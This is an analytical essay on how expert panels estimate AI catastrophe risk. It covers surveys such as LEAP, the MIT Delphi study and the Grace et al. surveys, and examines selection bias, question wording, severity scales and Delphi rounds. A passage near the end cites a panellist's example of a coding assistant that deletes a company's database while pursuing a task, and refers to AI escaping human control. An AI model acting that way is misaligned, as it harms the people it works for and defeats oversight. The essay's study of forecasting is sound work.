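The first row gives the medians for AI specialists and for superforecasters. At one point in the interview, Karger gives 6% and 1% as the AI figures, but those are the estimates for extinction from any cause. The two groups differed by a factor of about eight on extinction through AI and only about two on the broader catastrophe. When the organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among the dangers, both groups still gave AI the largest share. A charity choosing where to spend its next grant might therefore have made the same decision with either panel.

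Months of argument did little to bring the groups' views closer. The format may be part of the reason, since participants had 59 questions to discuss and some contributed very little. One recalled that only about a third of the team joined the discussion. Part of the disagreement was about how powerful AI would become. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of the risk of human extinction from AI when told to assume that human-level or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070.

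The specialists may also have shared assumptions from outside their technical work. About 42% of them had attended meetings of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* describes the movement as increasingly focused on AI as a threat to humanity's existence. This shared background makes the specialists' agreement with one another weaker evidence, but it does not show that they were wrong, because people may join such a movement after concluding that the danger is high.

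Drop-out makes persuasion harder to measure in a tournament this long. If five specialists say 10% and five say 1%, their average is 5.5%. If three of those who said 10% then leave, the average falls to 3.6% although nobody has changed their mind. A mixed panel's average falls in the same way if specialists leave faster than superforecasters. Organisers should report drop-out for each group and measure movement only among people who answered both the first and the last round.

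The institute then ran a smaller study to find out why the disagreement lasted. It brought together 22 people, some who put the risk from AI at 25% and some who put it at 0.1%. By Karger's account they spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and came to understand each other's arguments, but converged very little. The organisers also looked for events before 2030 that might settle the dispute. Learning the outcome of even the most useful of these would be expected to close the gap by only about one percentage point.

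The two sides agreed on more than their headline figures suggest, and much of their disagreement was about timing. Both gave about a 90% chance that AI would outperform people in at least 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance to a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, over the next thousand years, and the worried group gave 40%.

Recruiting only specialists or only superforecasters largely determines a panel's answer, and later discussion is unlikely to change it. For distant catastrophes, it is better to recruit both groups and publish their figures separately, even if one group's record of accuracy later justifies giving it more weight. The choice may matter less for nearer events. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median specialist and the median superforecaster both gave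 a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict an AI system's first public release on safety grounds by 2030.

### Four professions in 2026

Surveys of economists, foreign policy experts, national security officials and AI researchers all appeared between July and November 2026. The groups answered different questions, so their answers are a poor guide to which profession worries most.

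The University of Chicago's Clark Center regularly asks more than 80 economists to respond to short statements, according to its *US Economic Experts Panel* page. Its *AI Risks* (2026), published in September, opens with the fear that AI could wipe out the human race, but the question it leads up to is how worrying the investment boom is for the economy. The largest computing companies are set to invest about $800 billion in the year, so an economist could be very worried about the boom and still think extinction absurd.

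In July the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, published the views of 350 foreign policy experts. Its questionnaire, *AI and the Next Global Order*, asked how advanced AI and its governance would "reshape international order by 2035". *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future* reports that more than 80% expected governance to be fragmented, and only 5% thought domestic institutions would keep pace. More than 70% named a serious AI accident as the most likely trigger for change, but this is a judgment about what would make governments act, and a respondent could make it while thinking such an accident improbable.

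The AI researchers in the survey Sandle reported in November expressed a policy preference. One might want to slow or stop AI development because catastrophe seems likely, another because even a 1% chance is too much.

Only the national security officials gave probabilities of disaster, and their answers depended heavily on the event:

| Event | Officials' answers |
|---|---|
| AI operates outside human control within ten years | Median 33%; the middle half of answers ran from 15% to 75% |
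| AI causes a catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050 | 40% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance, and 26% gave at least 10% |
| AI causes human extinction within 50 years | Most respondents gave less than 1% |

The press release for this survey reported the median in the first row as a share of people, stating that "33% expected that scenario to occur". It also highlighted that 61% put the risk of catastrophe at or above the level they would accept. That 61% is about 34 people, because only 56 of the 111 respondents gave usable answers to both questions.

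These surveys cannot show how much of the spread among the four professions comes from wording and how much from who answered, because each profession was asked a different question. Other comparisons give a rough idea of the size of each effect. The same officials gave a median of 33% for loss of control but typically answered below 1% for extinction, a difference of more than 30 times. Most of that difference is a sensible response to a more extreme event rather than confusion over words. In the 2022 tournament, groups answering the same question differed by a factor of about eight. Either effect is large enough to make professions appear to disagree widely.

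To separate the effect of a question's wording from the effect of who is asked, organisers can give several groups the same questionnaire. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* did this between October 2025 and February 2026, surveying 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 highly accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. An even better design would randomly assign members of each group one of two versions of a question. Comparing the versions within a group would then show the effect of wording, and comparing groups on the same version would show the effect of who was asked.

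### AI experts and the public

Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024), in *Misalignments in AI Perception*, used nearly identical questions to compare 119 academic AI experts with 1,110 members of the German public. (Their tables use 1,100 after exclusions.) The team wrote 71 short scenarios, from "creates many jobs" to "considers humans as a threat", and gave each person 15 at random. Participants rated how likely each one was within ten years, how risky, how useful and how positive overall. The team converted the six-point scales to scores from −100 to +100:

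| Average score | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 25.2 | 12.7 |
| Risk | 19.3 | 34.7 |
| Benefit | 15.3 | −5.2 |
| Overall view | −4.0 | −19.7 |

These scores are not probabilities, so a likelihood score of 25.2 does not mean a 25.2% chance. The experts expected more of the scenarios to come true than the public did, but they thought AI was much less likely to destroy humanity or escape human control.

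Brauner and colleagues also estimated how strongly each group's view of risk and benefit predicted its overall view of AI. Among experts, a 10-point higher benefit score went with an overall view 6.2 points more favourable, while a 10-point higher risk score went with one 2.0 points less favourable, so benefit counted about three times as much as risk. For the public, the figures were 7.0 and 3.6, so benefit counted about twice as much. The ratio for experts is imprecise because there were so few of them. Given the margin of error on the risk effect alone, it could be anywhere from about two to seven.

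An expert panel asked whether AI is "acceptable" would thus answer according to how its own members weigh risk and benefit. But expertise may not fully explain the difference between the experts and the public. The experts were 78% male with a median age of 36.5, while the public sample was about half male with a median age of 51. People who like AI are also more likely to go into the field. And 62 of the 119 people in the expert sample described themselves as well informed or as having basic knowledge, rather than as experts.

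### Who answers, and who doesn't

After organisers choose whom to invite, each invitee decides whether to take part. This self-selection distorts the average estimate if people with a particular belief are more or less willing to answer than others.

Take a population of 1,000 specialists, of whom 200 believe that a catastrophe has a 30% chance and 800 believe that it has a 2% chance. The true average belief is

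0.2 × 30% + 0.8 × 2% = 7.6%

Now suppose the worried specialists answer three times as often, with 30% of them replying and 10% of the others. The organisers receive 60 worried answers and 80 unworried ones, and their average is

(60 × 30% + 80 × 2%) / 140 = 14%

The survey average is nearly double the population average, even though everyone answered honestly. Inviting more people would not bring it down. The median is more accurate here, since it is 2% both in the population and among those who replied. But if the worried specialists answered more than four times as often as the others, they would become the majority of respondents and the median would rise to 30%.

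There is a general formula for the error. If r is each person's chance of responding, b is that person's belief and r̄ is the average response rate, then

respondents' mean − population mean = Cov(r, b) / r̄

The covariance, Cov(r, b), measures how much responding and belief vary together. In the example it is 0.896 percentage points, and dividing by the response rate of 0.14 gives the error of 6.4 points. A low response rate does not bias the average if responding is unrelated to belief, but for a given covariance, a lower rate produces a larger error.

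The officials' survey shows how such a connection can arise. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues sent 350 invitations through professional networks and took suggestions from participants. Of those who completed the survey, 85% worked on AI risks or opportunities in their jobs, and the team acknowledges that the sample probably over-represents people interested in AI risk. A $150 payment may have drawn in a few less interested people.

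Organisers can check for this and for three related problems:

| Problem | Check |
|---|---|
| Self-selection | Publish a table of invitations, replies and average answers for each way of recruiting people |
| Low response | Compare people who answered at once with those who needed reminders |
| Professional interest | Ask about employers, funding and investments, then compare the answers of people with and without a stake |
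| Rating only one's own field | Have some panellists, chosen at random, rate risks outside their field as well |

Comparing early and late responders works because people who reply only after a reminder may resemble those who never reply. In the example, suppose 40 worried and 40 unworried people answer the first email, with an average of 16%, and 20 worried and 40 unworried people answer a reminder, with an average of 11.3%. The drop suggests that the majority who never reply are even less worried, and in this example their average is 6.6%. The comparison can mislead if the news changes between the early and late replies. The officials' survey ran from 30 April to 15 July 2026, and Anthropic released a new model, Claude Mythos 5, on 9 June, so a difference between May and July answers might reflect a real change of opinion.

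Reweighting can correct the average. If the organisers knew that worried specialists made up 20% of the population, they could count each worried answer as one third of an answer, which would bring the average back to 7.6%. In practice they don't know how many people hold the belief they are trying to measure. They have to weight answers by characteristics they do know for the whole population, such as employer, country or research topic, and this corrects the error only as far as those characteristics predict belief.

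Professional interests can bias panellists' estimates of risk upwards or downwards. The Clark Center's column mentions the cynical view that leading AI companies exaggerate the power of their technology before selling shares to the public. The same companies might play down the danger to avoid regulation. A panel's sponsor may also have an interest. The Future of Life Institute, which supported the officials' survey, also published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligent AI until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Readers can allow for such interests only if the organisers disclose them.

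When panellists rate only their own field, as in the MIT study, one risk may score higher than another only because different people rated it. Biologists may give engineered viruses a high figure because they understand the danger, or because people who fear it chose to study biology. Brauner and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning scenarios at random, but that meant asking people about things they knew little about. A panel can combine the two methods by having specialists rate their own field and a random subset of them rate two or three others. The organisers can then see whether specialists in a risk consistently rate it higher than outsiders do.

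## Writing questions whose answers can be compared and checked

Two panellists could answer "How likely is serious harm from AI?" with 90% and 1% without disagreeing, because one may be thinking of a chatbot that gives a patient dangerous advice and the other of a war. Before organisers can compare answers or check them later, they have to specify the event, the threshold at which it counts, the time limit, the scenario panellists should assume, the role AI must play in causing the event, and the rule for deciding afterwards whether it happened (the resolution criterion).

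Suppose the organisers are mainly interested in attacks on hospitals. They could repair the question one part at a time:

| Part | What the vague question leaves open | Wording that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Any harm, from bad advice to war | A single cyberattack disrupts hospitals in the European Union |
| Threshold | How much disruption is serious | At least 50 hospitals cancel planned operations for at least 24 hours |
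| Time limit | This year or this century | Between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029 |
| Scenario | Whether to assume new safeguards | Allow for whatever new laws and defences you expect |
| Role of AI | Whether it is enough that the attackers used AI to write one email | The attackers used an AI system to find or exploit the weakness that let them in |
| Resolution criterion | Who decides, and on what evidence | The EU's cybersecurity agency or a national authority confirms all this in a public report by 31 December 2030 |

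The complete question would read:

> What is the probability that, between 1 January 2027 and 31 December 2029, a single cyberattack will force at least 50 hospitals in the European Union to cancel planned operations for at least 24 hours, and that the attackers will have used an AI system to find or exploit the weakness that let them in? Allow for whatever new laws and defences you expect. The event counts as having happened if the EU's cybersecurity agency or a national authority confirms all this in a public report by 31 December 2030.

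The role of AI is usually the hardest part to establish. Investigators may never learn which tools the criminals used, and under this rule an unproven case counts as a no. Panellists are therefore partly forecasting what investigators will find out. The scenario also affects whether anyone can check the answers. If the organisers had told panellists to assume no new safeguards, and governments then introduced some, nobody could score the forecasts.

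A single word in the resolution criterion can change how a question resolves. In a survey that closed on 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the *initial* public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Two days later, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The suspension did not count because Anthropic had already released both models.

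### Three figures for AI catastrophe

That survey was the ninth wave of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the institute launched in June 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts who answer new questions roughly every month. The experts include highly cited computer scientists, economists, technical staff at leading AI companies and policy specialists. Superforecasters and members of the public also answer, and panellists explain their reasoning in writing.

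For many questions about quantities, LEAP's organisers ask for three numbers instead of one. The median expert thought people would use generative AI in 18% of American working hours in 2030, and saw a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. The organisers can use these ranges to check whether panellists are well calibrated, in which case about a quarter of outcomes will fall below their lower figures.

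LEAP's ninth wave and the MIT Delphi study by Saeri and colleagues produced three figures for roughly the next five years that seem impossible to reconcile:

| | LEAP: major harm event | LEAP: global catastrophe | MIT: catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | At least 50 | More than 10% of humanity | More than 1 million |
| Financial damage | Or $100 billion | Does not count | Or more than $100 billion |
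| Other harms | Do not count | Do not count | Or, for example, authoritarian lock-in |
| Role of AI | AI drives the event | AI directly causes the catastrophe | Harm comes from one of 24 risks, here dangerous capabilities |
| Scenario | None | None | No new AI-specific safeguards |
| Deadline | 2031 | 2030 | Late 2030 |
| Type of average | Median | Median | Mean |
| Experts' answer | About 15% | 0.3% | 21.5% |

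The 0.3% comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), which also gives the experts' figures for later dates: 2% by 2050 and 5% by 2100. The 15% does not appear in the institute's results and has to be calculated.

### Reading a conditional forecast

The median LEAP expert gave a 62% chance of a major harm event by the end of 2050. Superforecasters gave 70% and the public 35%. Experts and superforecasters also gave a one-in-four chance of such an event by 2031 and an even chance by 2035, but only on the condition that it happens. A reader who misses the condition will report a 25% chance by 2031. To remove the condition, multiply the two probabilities:

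0.62 × 0.25 = 0.155, or about 15%

The same calculation gives 31% by 2035.

These products are only approximate, because the median of a set of products need not equal the product of the medians. Here are three invented panellists whose median answers match LEAP's:

| Panellist | Chance by 2050 | Chance by 2031, if it happens | Chance by 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 40% | 12% |
| B | 62% | 10% | 6.2% |
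| C | 90% | 25% | 22.5% |
| Median | 62% | 25% | 12% |

Multiplying the medians gives 15.5%, but the median panellist's actual forecast is 12%. Only someone with the individual answers can calculate the right figure.

The condition is also slightly ambiguous. The institute's summary describes it only as a major AI-driven harm event "occurring". If panellists took this to mean at any time, even after 2050, the correct multiplier is the chance that such an event ever happens, which must be at least 62%. If that chance were 80%, the figure for 2031 would be 20%. As a rough check, a constant yearly risk that adds up to 62% by the end of 2050 would produce 16% to 20% by 2031, depending on whether the deadline is the start or the end of that year. So 15% is a reasonable reading, but it is too imprecise to quote to a decimal place.

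### What can account for the differences

LEAP's death threshold for a catastrophe is more than 800 million, about 800 times MIT's. Financial loss counts towards MIT's threshold but not LEAP's. An expert could therefore give LEAP's catastrophe a 0.3% chance and MIT's a 21.5% chance without contradiction. Saeri and colleagues cite similarly low estimates, 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, from earlier forecasting tournaments that asked about the deaths of a tenth of humanity, and they attribute the difference to their own more lenient definition. In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked four leading AI models a similar question, and their median answer was 0.47%. This agreement is weak support because the models' training data may include the earlier human forecasts, but the pattern suggests the threshold accounts for much of the gap.

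It is harder to explain why MIT's 21.5% is higher than LEAP's 15%, because LEAP's lower threshold ought to make its figure the higher one. A single AI-driven event that killed a million people or did more than $100 billion of damage would meet both thresholds, but much smaller disasters would meet only LEAP's. LEAP's question also covers everything AI might do, while the 21.5% is for one risk out of 24.

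The list of other harms may explain this. The word "or" makes a threshold easier to reach, and the MIT scale covered ten kinds of harm. MIT FutureTech, the research group that published the scale, says panellists had to use the highest level that any kind of harm reached. A panellist who thought AI might create a "total surveillance state" could assign points to catastrophe without expecting anyone to die.

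Losses can also build up gradually on the MIT scale, whereas LEAP's question is about an event. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes a panellist who called the MIT question "severely flawed" for this reason. If AI leaves 200 graphic designers who earn $50,000 each unemployed for a year, the damage exceeds the $1 million minimum for "substantial" financial harm, even if society as a whole benefits. By the same reasoning, two million such workers would amount to a $100 billion catastrophe.

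Dividing the financial threshold by the number of deaths gives a sense of how differently these "or" clauses work:

| Threshold | Damage treated as equivalent to one death |
|---|---|
| MIT: 1 million deaths or $100 billion | $100,000 |
| Institute's questions to AI models: 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| LEAP: 50 deaths or $100 billion | $2 billion |

These figures, which nobody intended as valuations of human life, show that the MIT threshold is easier to reach through financial losses and LEAP's through deaths. The answers may therefore be about quite different disasters, even though both thresholds include $100 billion.

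The scenario probably explains part of the difference too. MIT's 21.5% assumes no new safeguards, while LEAP's experts could allow for whatever safeguards they expected. When the MIT panel assumed cost-effective safeguards, its figure fell to 12%. Another part of the difference may come from the type of average, since a few very high answers raise a mean but hardly affect a median. In the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues, estimates of the chance of extremely bad outcomes from advanced AI had a mean of 9% and a median of 5%. If the MIT answers were similarly distributed, a mean of 21.5% would correspond to a median of about 12%. Saeri and colleagues have published their data, so anyone can calculate the actual median.

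Panel membership is the hardest influence to judge. In LEAP's first three waves, Murphy and colleagues found only small differences among computer scientists, economists, people in industry and policy specialists, so profession alone is unlikely to explain much. But LEAP's organisers sought out prominent people in each field, while the MIT team also accepted volunteers with experience of AI risk, and the two groups may differ in ways unrelated to profession.

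No one has measured how much each of these explanations matters, because neither panel answered the other's question. The 21.5% also doesn't show how likely the MIT panel thought a million deaths was. Panellists gave a single number for the whole catastrophic level, so their probability for deaths alone could be 20% or 0.2%. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) nevertheless put the odds at one in five that AI would acquire the abilities of a dangerous weapon or do harm on a scale "that could kill millions". Organisers can prevent this misreading by asking about deaths, money and political harm separately. They can also copy one question word for word from an existing panel, so that readers can compare at least one pair of figures.

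### Averaging severity levels

The MIT panel's mean severity score is the same for a certain "3" as for an even chance of "1" or "5". But a "5" means more than a million deaths, so an even chance of it is an expected toll of more than 500,000. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, an interactive chart of the Delphi results, labels the mean score "expected severity" on its horizontal axis.

MIT FutureTech illustrates the calculation with a risk that scores 2.55. The table sets it beside two invented risks with the same score:

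| Probabilities for levels 1 to 5 | Expected severity | Chance of level 3 or worse | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20%, 30%, 30%, 15%, 5% | 2.55 | 50% | 5% |
| 0%, 45%, 55%, 0%, 0% | 2.55 | 55% | 0% |
| 61.25%, 0%, 0%, 0%, 38.75% | 2.55 | 38.75% | 38.75% |

The chart's vertical axis shows the chance of level 3 or worse. All three risks would appear at the same severity score, with the one most likely to be catastrophic at the bottom. A reader looking for the most urgent danger would pick the risk that has no chance of catastrophe. Publishing the probability of each level is safer, as is asking directly for numbers of deaths or dollars where the harm is countable.

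Levels need clear boundaries as well. On the MIT scale, "severe" financial loss ends at $10 billion and "catastrophic" loss begins at $100 billion, so a loss of $50 billion fits neither level. The scale also did not work for one risk, the mistreatment of AI systems, because none of its ten kinds of harm applied to them. The organisers told panellists to adapt the column on human rights, but many found this difficult, and Saeri and colleagues left the results for this risk out of their main charts.

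### Adding up separate risks

The MIT panel gave 18 risks at least a 10% chance of leading to catastrophe. If each had exactly a 10% chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 0.85, or 85%

But the panel never judged this joint probability, and the risks are unlikely to be independent. Some overlap by definition. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, the resulting disaster could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks".

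A common cause can lower the joint probability even when the individual ones stay the same. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that AI advances very fast, in which case each of the 18 risks has a 40% chance of leading to catastrophe. Otherwise each has a 2.5% chance. Every risk still has a 10% chance overall, because 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 2.5% = 10%. But the chance of at least one catastrophe is now about 49%:

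0.2 × (1 − 0.6¹⁸) + 0.8 × (1 − 0.975¹⁸) = 0.49

If several risks each had a 10% probability and overlapped completely, the probability that at least one occurs would also be 10%. The panel's published averages are consistent with any probability of at least one risk occurring from 21.5%, the average for the largest single risk, up to 100%, so the only way to find out what panellists believe about this overall probability is to ask them for it.

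### Asking about harm from all causes

Slattery (2026), in *[New Paper] Prioritizing Risks from AI*, summarised the MIT results on an online forum, where a reader named Vasco Grilo asked how much the probabilities would change if they covered every source of risk. Grilo suggested that if they would hardly change, AI may not have added much danger, and people may associate it with existing dangers because it is becoming part of almost everything. The MIT team did not ask about all causes, so its results cannot answer Grilo's question.

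LEAP's organisers also asked about catastrophe from any cause, using the same threshold of a tenth of humanity. The median expert gave it a 4.2% chance by 2050 and a 10% chance by 2100, compared with 2% and 5% for catastrophe caused by AI. Asking both questions provides a simple test of consistency, since no panellist can sensibly give AI a higher probability than all causes together. Forecasts for all causes are also easier to compare with history, because they cover wars and epidemics, which have a historical record that AI catastrophes lack.

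LEAP's experts also gave answers for two scenarios for 2030. AI is a capable assistant in the slow scenario, and it matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work in the rapid one.

| Chance of AI catastrophe | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The institute describes the difference as roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but it is more than twelvefold for 2030. With rapid progress, the median expert put catastrophe from any cause at 15% by 2100, which leaves about 5% for causes other than AI. With slow progress, the median expert attributed about 30% of the total to AI, so an AI risk of 2% implies a total of roughly 7%, which again leaves about 5% for other causes. These subtractions are rough because the figures are medians, but they suggest an answer to Grilo, at least for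 this panel, whose members seem to think that AI adds to other dangers rather than relabelling them.

In their written explanations, panellists who attributed most of the risk to AI argued that a disaster in which AI plays no part is becoming hard to imagine. Others thought the remaining dangers were largely independent of AI. Two panellists who disagree about this could attribute very different shares of the same expected disaster to AI, which is another reason to define AI's role precisely.

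### How LEAP misreported one of its questions

LEAP's first wave, in 2025, included a question about the general pace of AI progress. The organisers described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for the end of 2030 and asked what percentage of LEAP panellists would then choose each one as the best match. The average expert predicted 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. In their paper of 10 November 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported these figures as the chances of rapid and slow progress.

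A predicted share of votes is not a probability. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (Bouchard, 2025) illustrates the difference with an election forecast. If a forecaster expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote, the candidate's chance of winning could be 70%, 80% or 90%, but is certainly not 55%.

The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, works through an example. Imagine a panellist who gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The panellist trusts the panel only partly, and gives it a 90% chance of choosing "rapid" if progress really is rapid and a 20% chance if it is not. The chance that the panel chooses "rapid" is then

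0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.36, or 36%

Suppose instead that 90% of panellists would vote for "rapid" if progress is rapid, and 20% would if it is not. For a panellist who believes there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, the expected share is also 36%. The panellist's best answer then depends on the scoring rule. It is 36% if organisers score the squared error, as titotal reports that LEAP did, and 20% if they score the absolute error, because progress will probably not be rapid.

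Bouchard first complained on a forum on 14 November that even the slow scenario involved a lot of progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher, and that panellists had no lower option. Three days later Connacher Murphy, the paper's lead author, agreed to make clear that the figures concerned the best match among three scenarios, but defended presenting them as probabilities. Bouchard raised the problem of vote shares on 20 November, and titotal then pursued it with the institute. By 2 December the institute had corrected the paper and its forum post, which now give 23% as the share of panellists expected to choose the rapid scenario.

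The organisers had a sensible reason to ask about a panel's future vote. People may still disagree in 2030 about how fast AI has progressed, but anyone can count a panel's votes, so the organisers can reward accurate predictions. The institute also said that its five main findings rested on many other questions, which titotal accepted. But the correction could not fix the answers. The scenario descriptions ran to about three and a half pages, with no reminder of the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted to misreading it. Nobody knows how many others misread it as the question they expected. Titotal recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding a separate question about the panel's future vote that the organisers can score.

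### How wording changes the answers

The best evidence on wording comes from surveys whose organisers gave different versions of a question to randomly chosen groups. In October 2023, Grace and colleagues asked about human extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, in three ways:

| Cause of extinction or disempowerment | Median | Share of respondents giving at least about 10% |
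|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | 5% | 47% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| Future AI advances, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

Losing control of AI is only one way in which AI advances could cause extinction, so extinction by that route cannot be more probable than extinction from AI advances overall, yet its median estimate is twice as high. The share of respondents giving 10% or more (last column) differs by only four percentage points, but that was enough to double the median because many respondents choose round numbers such as 5% and 10%. With groups of 1,321 and 661 people, a difference of that size could also be chance.

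The same survey found much larger effects in questions about timing. Researchers gave even odds that machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but every *occupation* only by 2116. Since occupations consist largely of tasks, most of that 69-year gap is difficult to justify. Grace and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to one word, because the question about occupations followed several others about particular jobs, and only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue undisrupted.

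Even the format of the answer affected the forecasts. Some respondents gave a probability for each year on a list, while others gave a year for each listed probability. Answers in the first format implied an even chance of machines outperforming people at every task within 34 years, compared with 17 years in the second. Grace and colleagues combined the two formats in their main results. The answers are three years old, but the method is still good. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, also had people try the questions while explaining aloud what they thought each one meant.

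Very small probabilities are even harder. In a survey of the public by the Forecasting Research Institute, people who answered in percentages gave a median estimate of 5% for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When people answered in the form "1 in X", with examples such as the odds of a lightning strike, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times lower. Commenters on the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* suggested that percentages may lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99, or that the examples of rare events may have lowered the "1 in X" answers. The survey changed the format and the examples together, so its results can't separate their effects.

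An employee of the institute, writing in a personal capacity, expected specialists and superforecasters to be less affected because they had thought about the subject before or were used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even an effect a thousand times smaller would change an answer 750-fold, which is more than the roughly 70-fold gap between LEAP's 0.3% and MIT's 21.5%.

Panellists in the MIT study divided 100 points among five levels of severity, and this format may also have influenced the results. A panellist who thinks a catastrophe has a one-in-10,000 chance and works in whole points must write either 0 or 1, and 1 is a hundred times too high. One who has no idea might put 20 points on each level. The panel's averages for the two risks most likely to be catastrophic, 21.5% and 21.0%, are close to that even split. This could be a coincidence, and most of the other risks scored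 lower. Organisers could test the format's effect by giving half the panel a scale that combines "negligible" and "minor" into one level. If the average for catastrophe rises towards 25%, the even split for four levels, the format is producing part of the estimate.

Other response formats have their own problems. *How to Elicit Many Probabilities* (2013) describes a project in which doctors had to estimate thousands of probabilities about oesophageal cancer. When the doctors marked their answers on a line from 0 to 1, they seemed to space the marks for visual neatness. Asking them to picture 100 patients worked badly because the disease is rare in the Netherlands, where they practised. Choosing between lotteries took too long and involved situations they found hard to imagine.

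For a panel on AI catastrophe, a practical compromise is to ask for each very small probability twice, as a percentage and as "1 in X", with a few familiar risks of different sizes for comparison. If a panellist writes 1% in one box and 1 in 100,000 in the other, the organisers can ask which one they meant before calculating an average. The organisers should also randomise the order of the two formats, because the first answer will influence the second.

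## Using rounds and workshops to find out what the answers mean

Even when a question is carefully worded, panellists may have different scenarios in mind. Two engineers might both say there is a 10% chance that AI will cause a major blackout in Europe by the end of 2030. One is picturing a fault in the software that balances supply and demand on the grid, and the other a hostile state that uses AI to break into a power company's network. The first engineer would therefore spend money on testing the software, and the second on defending the network.

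Different figures can be just as misleading. Say three other panellists answer the same question with 2%, 10% and 30%, and a moderator asks what each had in mind:

| Panellist | First answer | Causes considered | Homes affected | Safeguards assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2% | Faults in the grid's own AI software | At least 1 million | Those already planned |
| B | 10% | Faults, and attackers using AI | At least 1 million | Only those in place today |
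| C | 30% | Faults, and attackers using AI | At least 100,000 | Those already planned |

They agree to count both causes, set the threshold at a million homes, and assume the planned safeguards are in place. A adds five percentage points for attacks, which raises A's estimate from 2% to 7%. B thinks the safeguards would prevent a fifth of the risk, which lowers B's estimate from 10% to 8%. C expects only three in ten of the smaller blackouts to reach a million homes, which lowers C's estimate from 30% to 9%. The gap between A and C has shrunk from 28 points to two. The remaining difference reflects a real disagreement, because C thinks power companies take longer to install security updates than A thinks they do.

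If the organisers had averaged the first answers, they would have reported 14%, but none of the three believes the risk is that high once they are all judging the same event.

### The Delphi method, round by round

The Delphi method is the usual written way to bring out such differences. *The participation of lifeworld experts in Delphi processes* lists its five main features: anonymous experts, a standard questionnaire, a statistical summary of the group's answers, anonymous feedback with a chance to revise, and at least one repetition. The aim is often consensus, which can include agreement that the panellists' views will not come any closer.

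The MIT study by Saeri and colleagues followed this pattern. In the first round, panellists gave ratings and could add written reasons. The organisers then charted the answers and removed the names from the comments. In the second round, panellists saw this material and could revise their ratings. The third round repeated this with the second round's results. One published example of the feedback opens with an AI-generated summary, followed by the panellists' own comments.

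Panellists received the questionnaire again with their earlier answers filled in. This saved them time, but it also made keeping an answer much easier than reconsidering it.

Organisers also need a rule for what counts as agreement. For five-point ratings of who is vulnerable to each risk and who is responsible for it, Saeri and colleagues required at least 90% of answers to be within one point of the median and more than 60% to match it exactly. (Their supplement gives 50% instead of 60%.) They did not set such a rule for the severity of harm, because each panellist had spread probabilities over several levels instead of choosing one.

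### What the written rounds left unclear

The item on AI welfare, which did not fit the MIT study's severity scale, shows how badly a written question can go wrong. It concerned the treatment of AI systems that might be sentient. The published comments show panellists answering at least two different questions:

| Harm the panellist had in mind | What the panellist expected |
|---|---|
| Suffering of AI systems | More than 99.999% likely to be nothing, but otherwise possibly far worse than all factory farming |
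| Harm from people wrongly treating AI systems as sentient | Low and medium levels of harm almost certain |

The first panellist should put nearly all 100 points on "negligible" and the second should put most of theirs on higher levels, even if they agree completely about how likely AI systems are to be sentient. The average of their points is not an estimate for either question. Saeri and colleagues found the same confusion in the ratings of responsibility, where panellists disagreed about whether the harm was to AI systems or to humans. They warn against reading the low scores as a judgment that the risk is unimportant.

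Other items had milder versions of this problem. One panellist counted deaths from AI-enhanced drones in Ukraine as harm from "dangerous capabilities", whereas another wrote about novices getting help with cyberattacks and biological weapons. Some panellists objected to the item on AI systems that pursue their own goals, saying that AI has no real goals. Another replied that a coding assistant that deletes a company's database while carrying out a task is pursuing a goal in the relevant sense. These panellists may have expected the same accidents and disagreed only about the word "goal".

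The "pragmatic mitigations" scenario was even more open to interpretation. For the risk of AI pursuing its own goals, one panellist expected much of the benefit to come from slowing AI progress and forcing AI companies to improve their internal security. Others thought of research on aligning AI with human values, or of keeping humans in command, and doubted that this would be enough. If one panellist's estimate falls by ten points under this scenario and another's by two, they may disagree about how well safeguards work, or they may have pictured different safeguards.

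Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they feared that a specific figure, such as a percentage of GDP, would influence the answers without meaning much even to specialists. A detailed list of policies would also have forced panellists to accept assumptions they might reject. A compromise is to keep the short description and ask each panellist to name the two or three measures they assumed.

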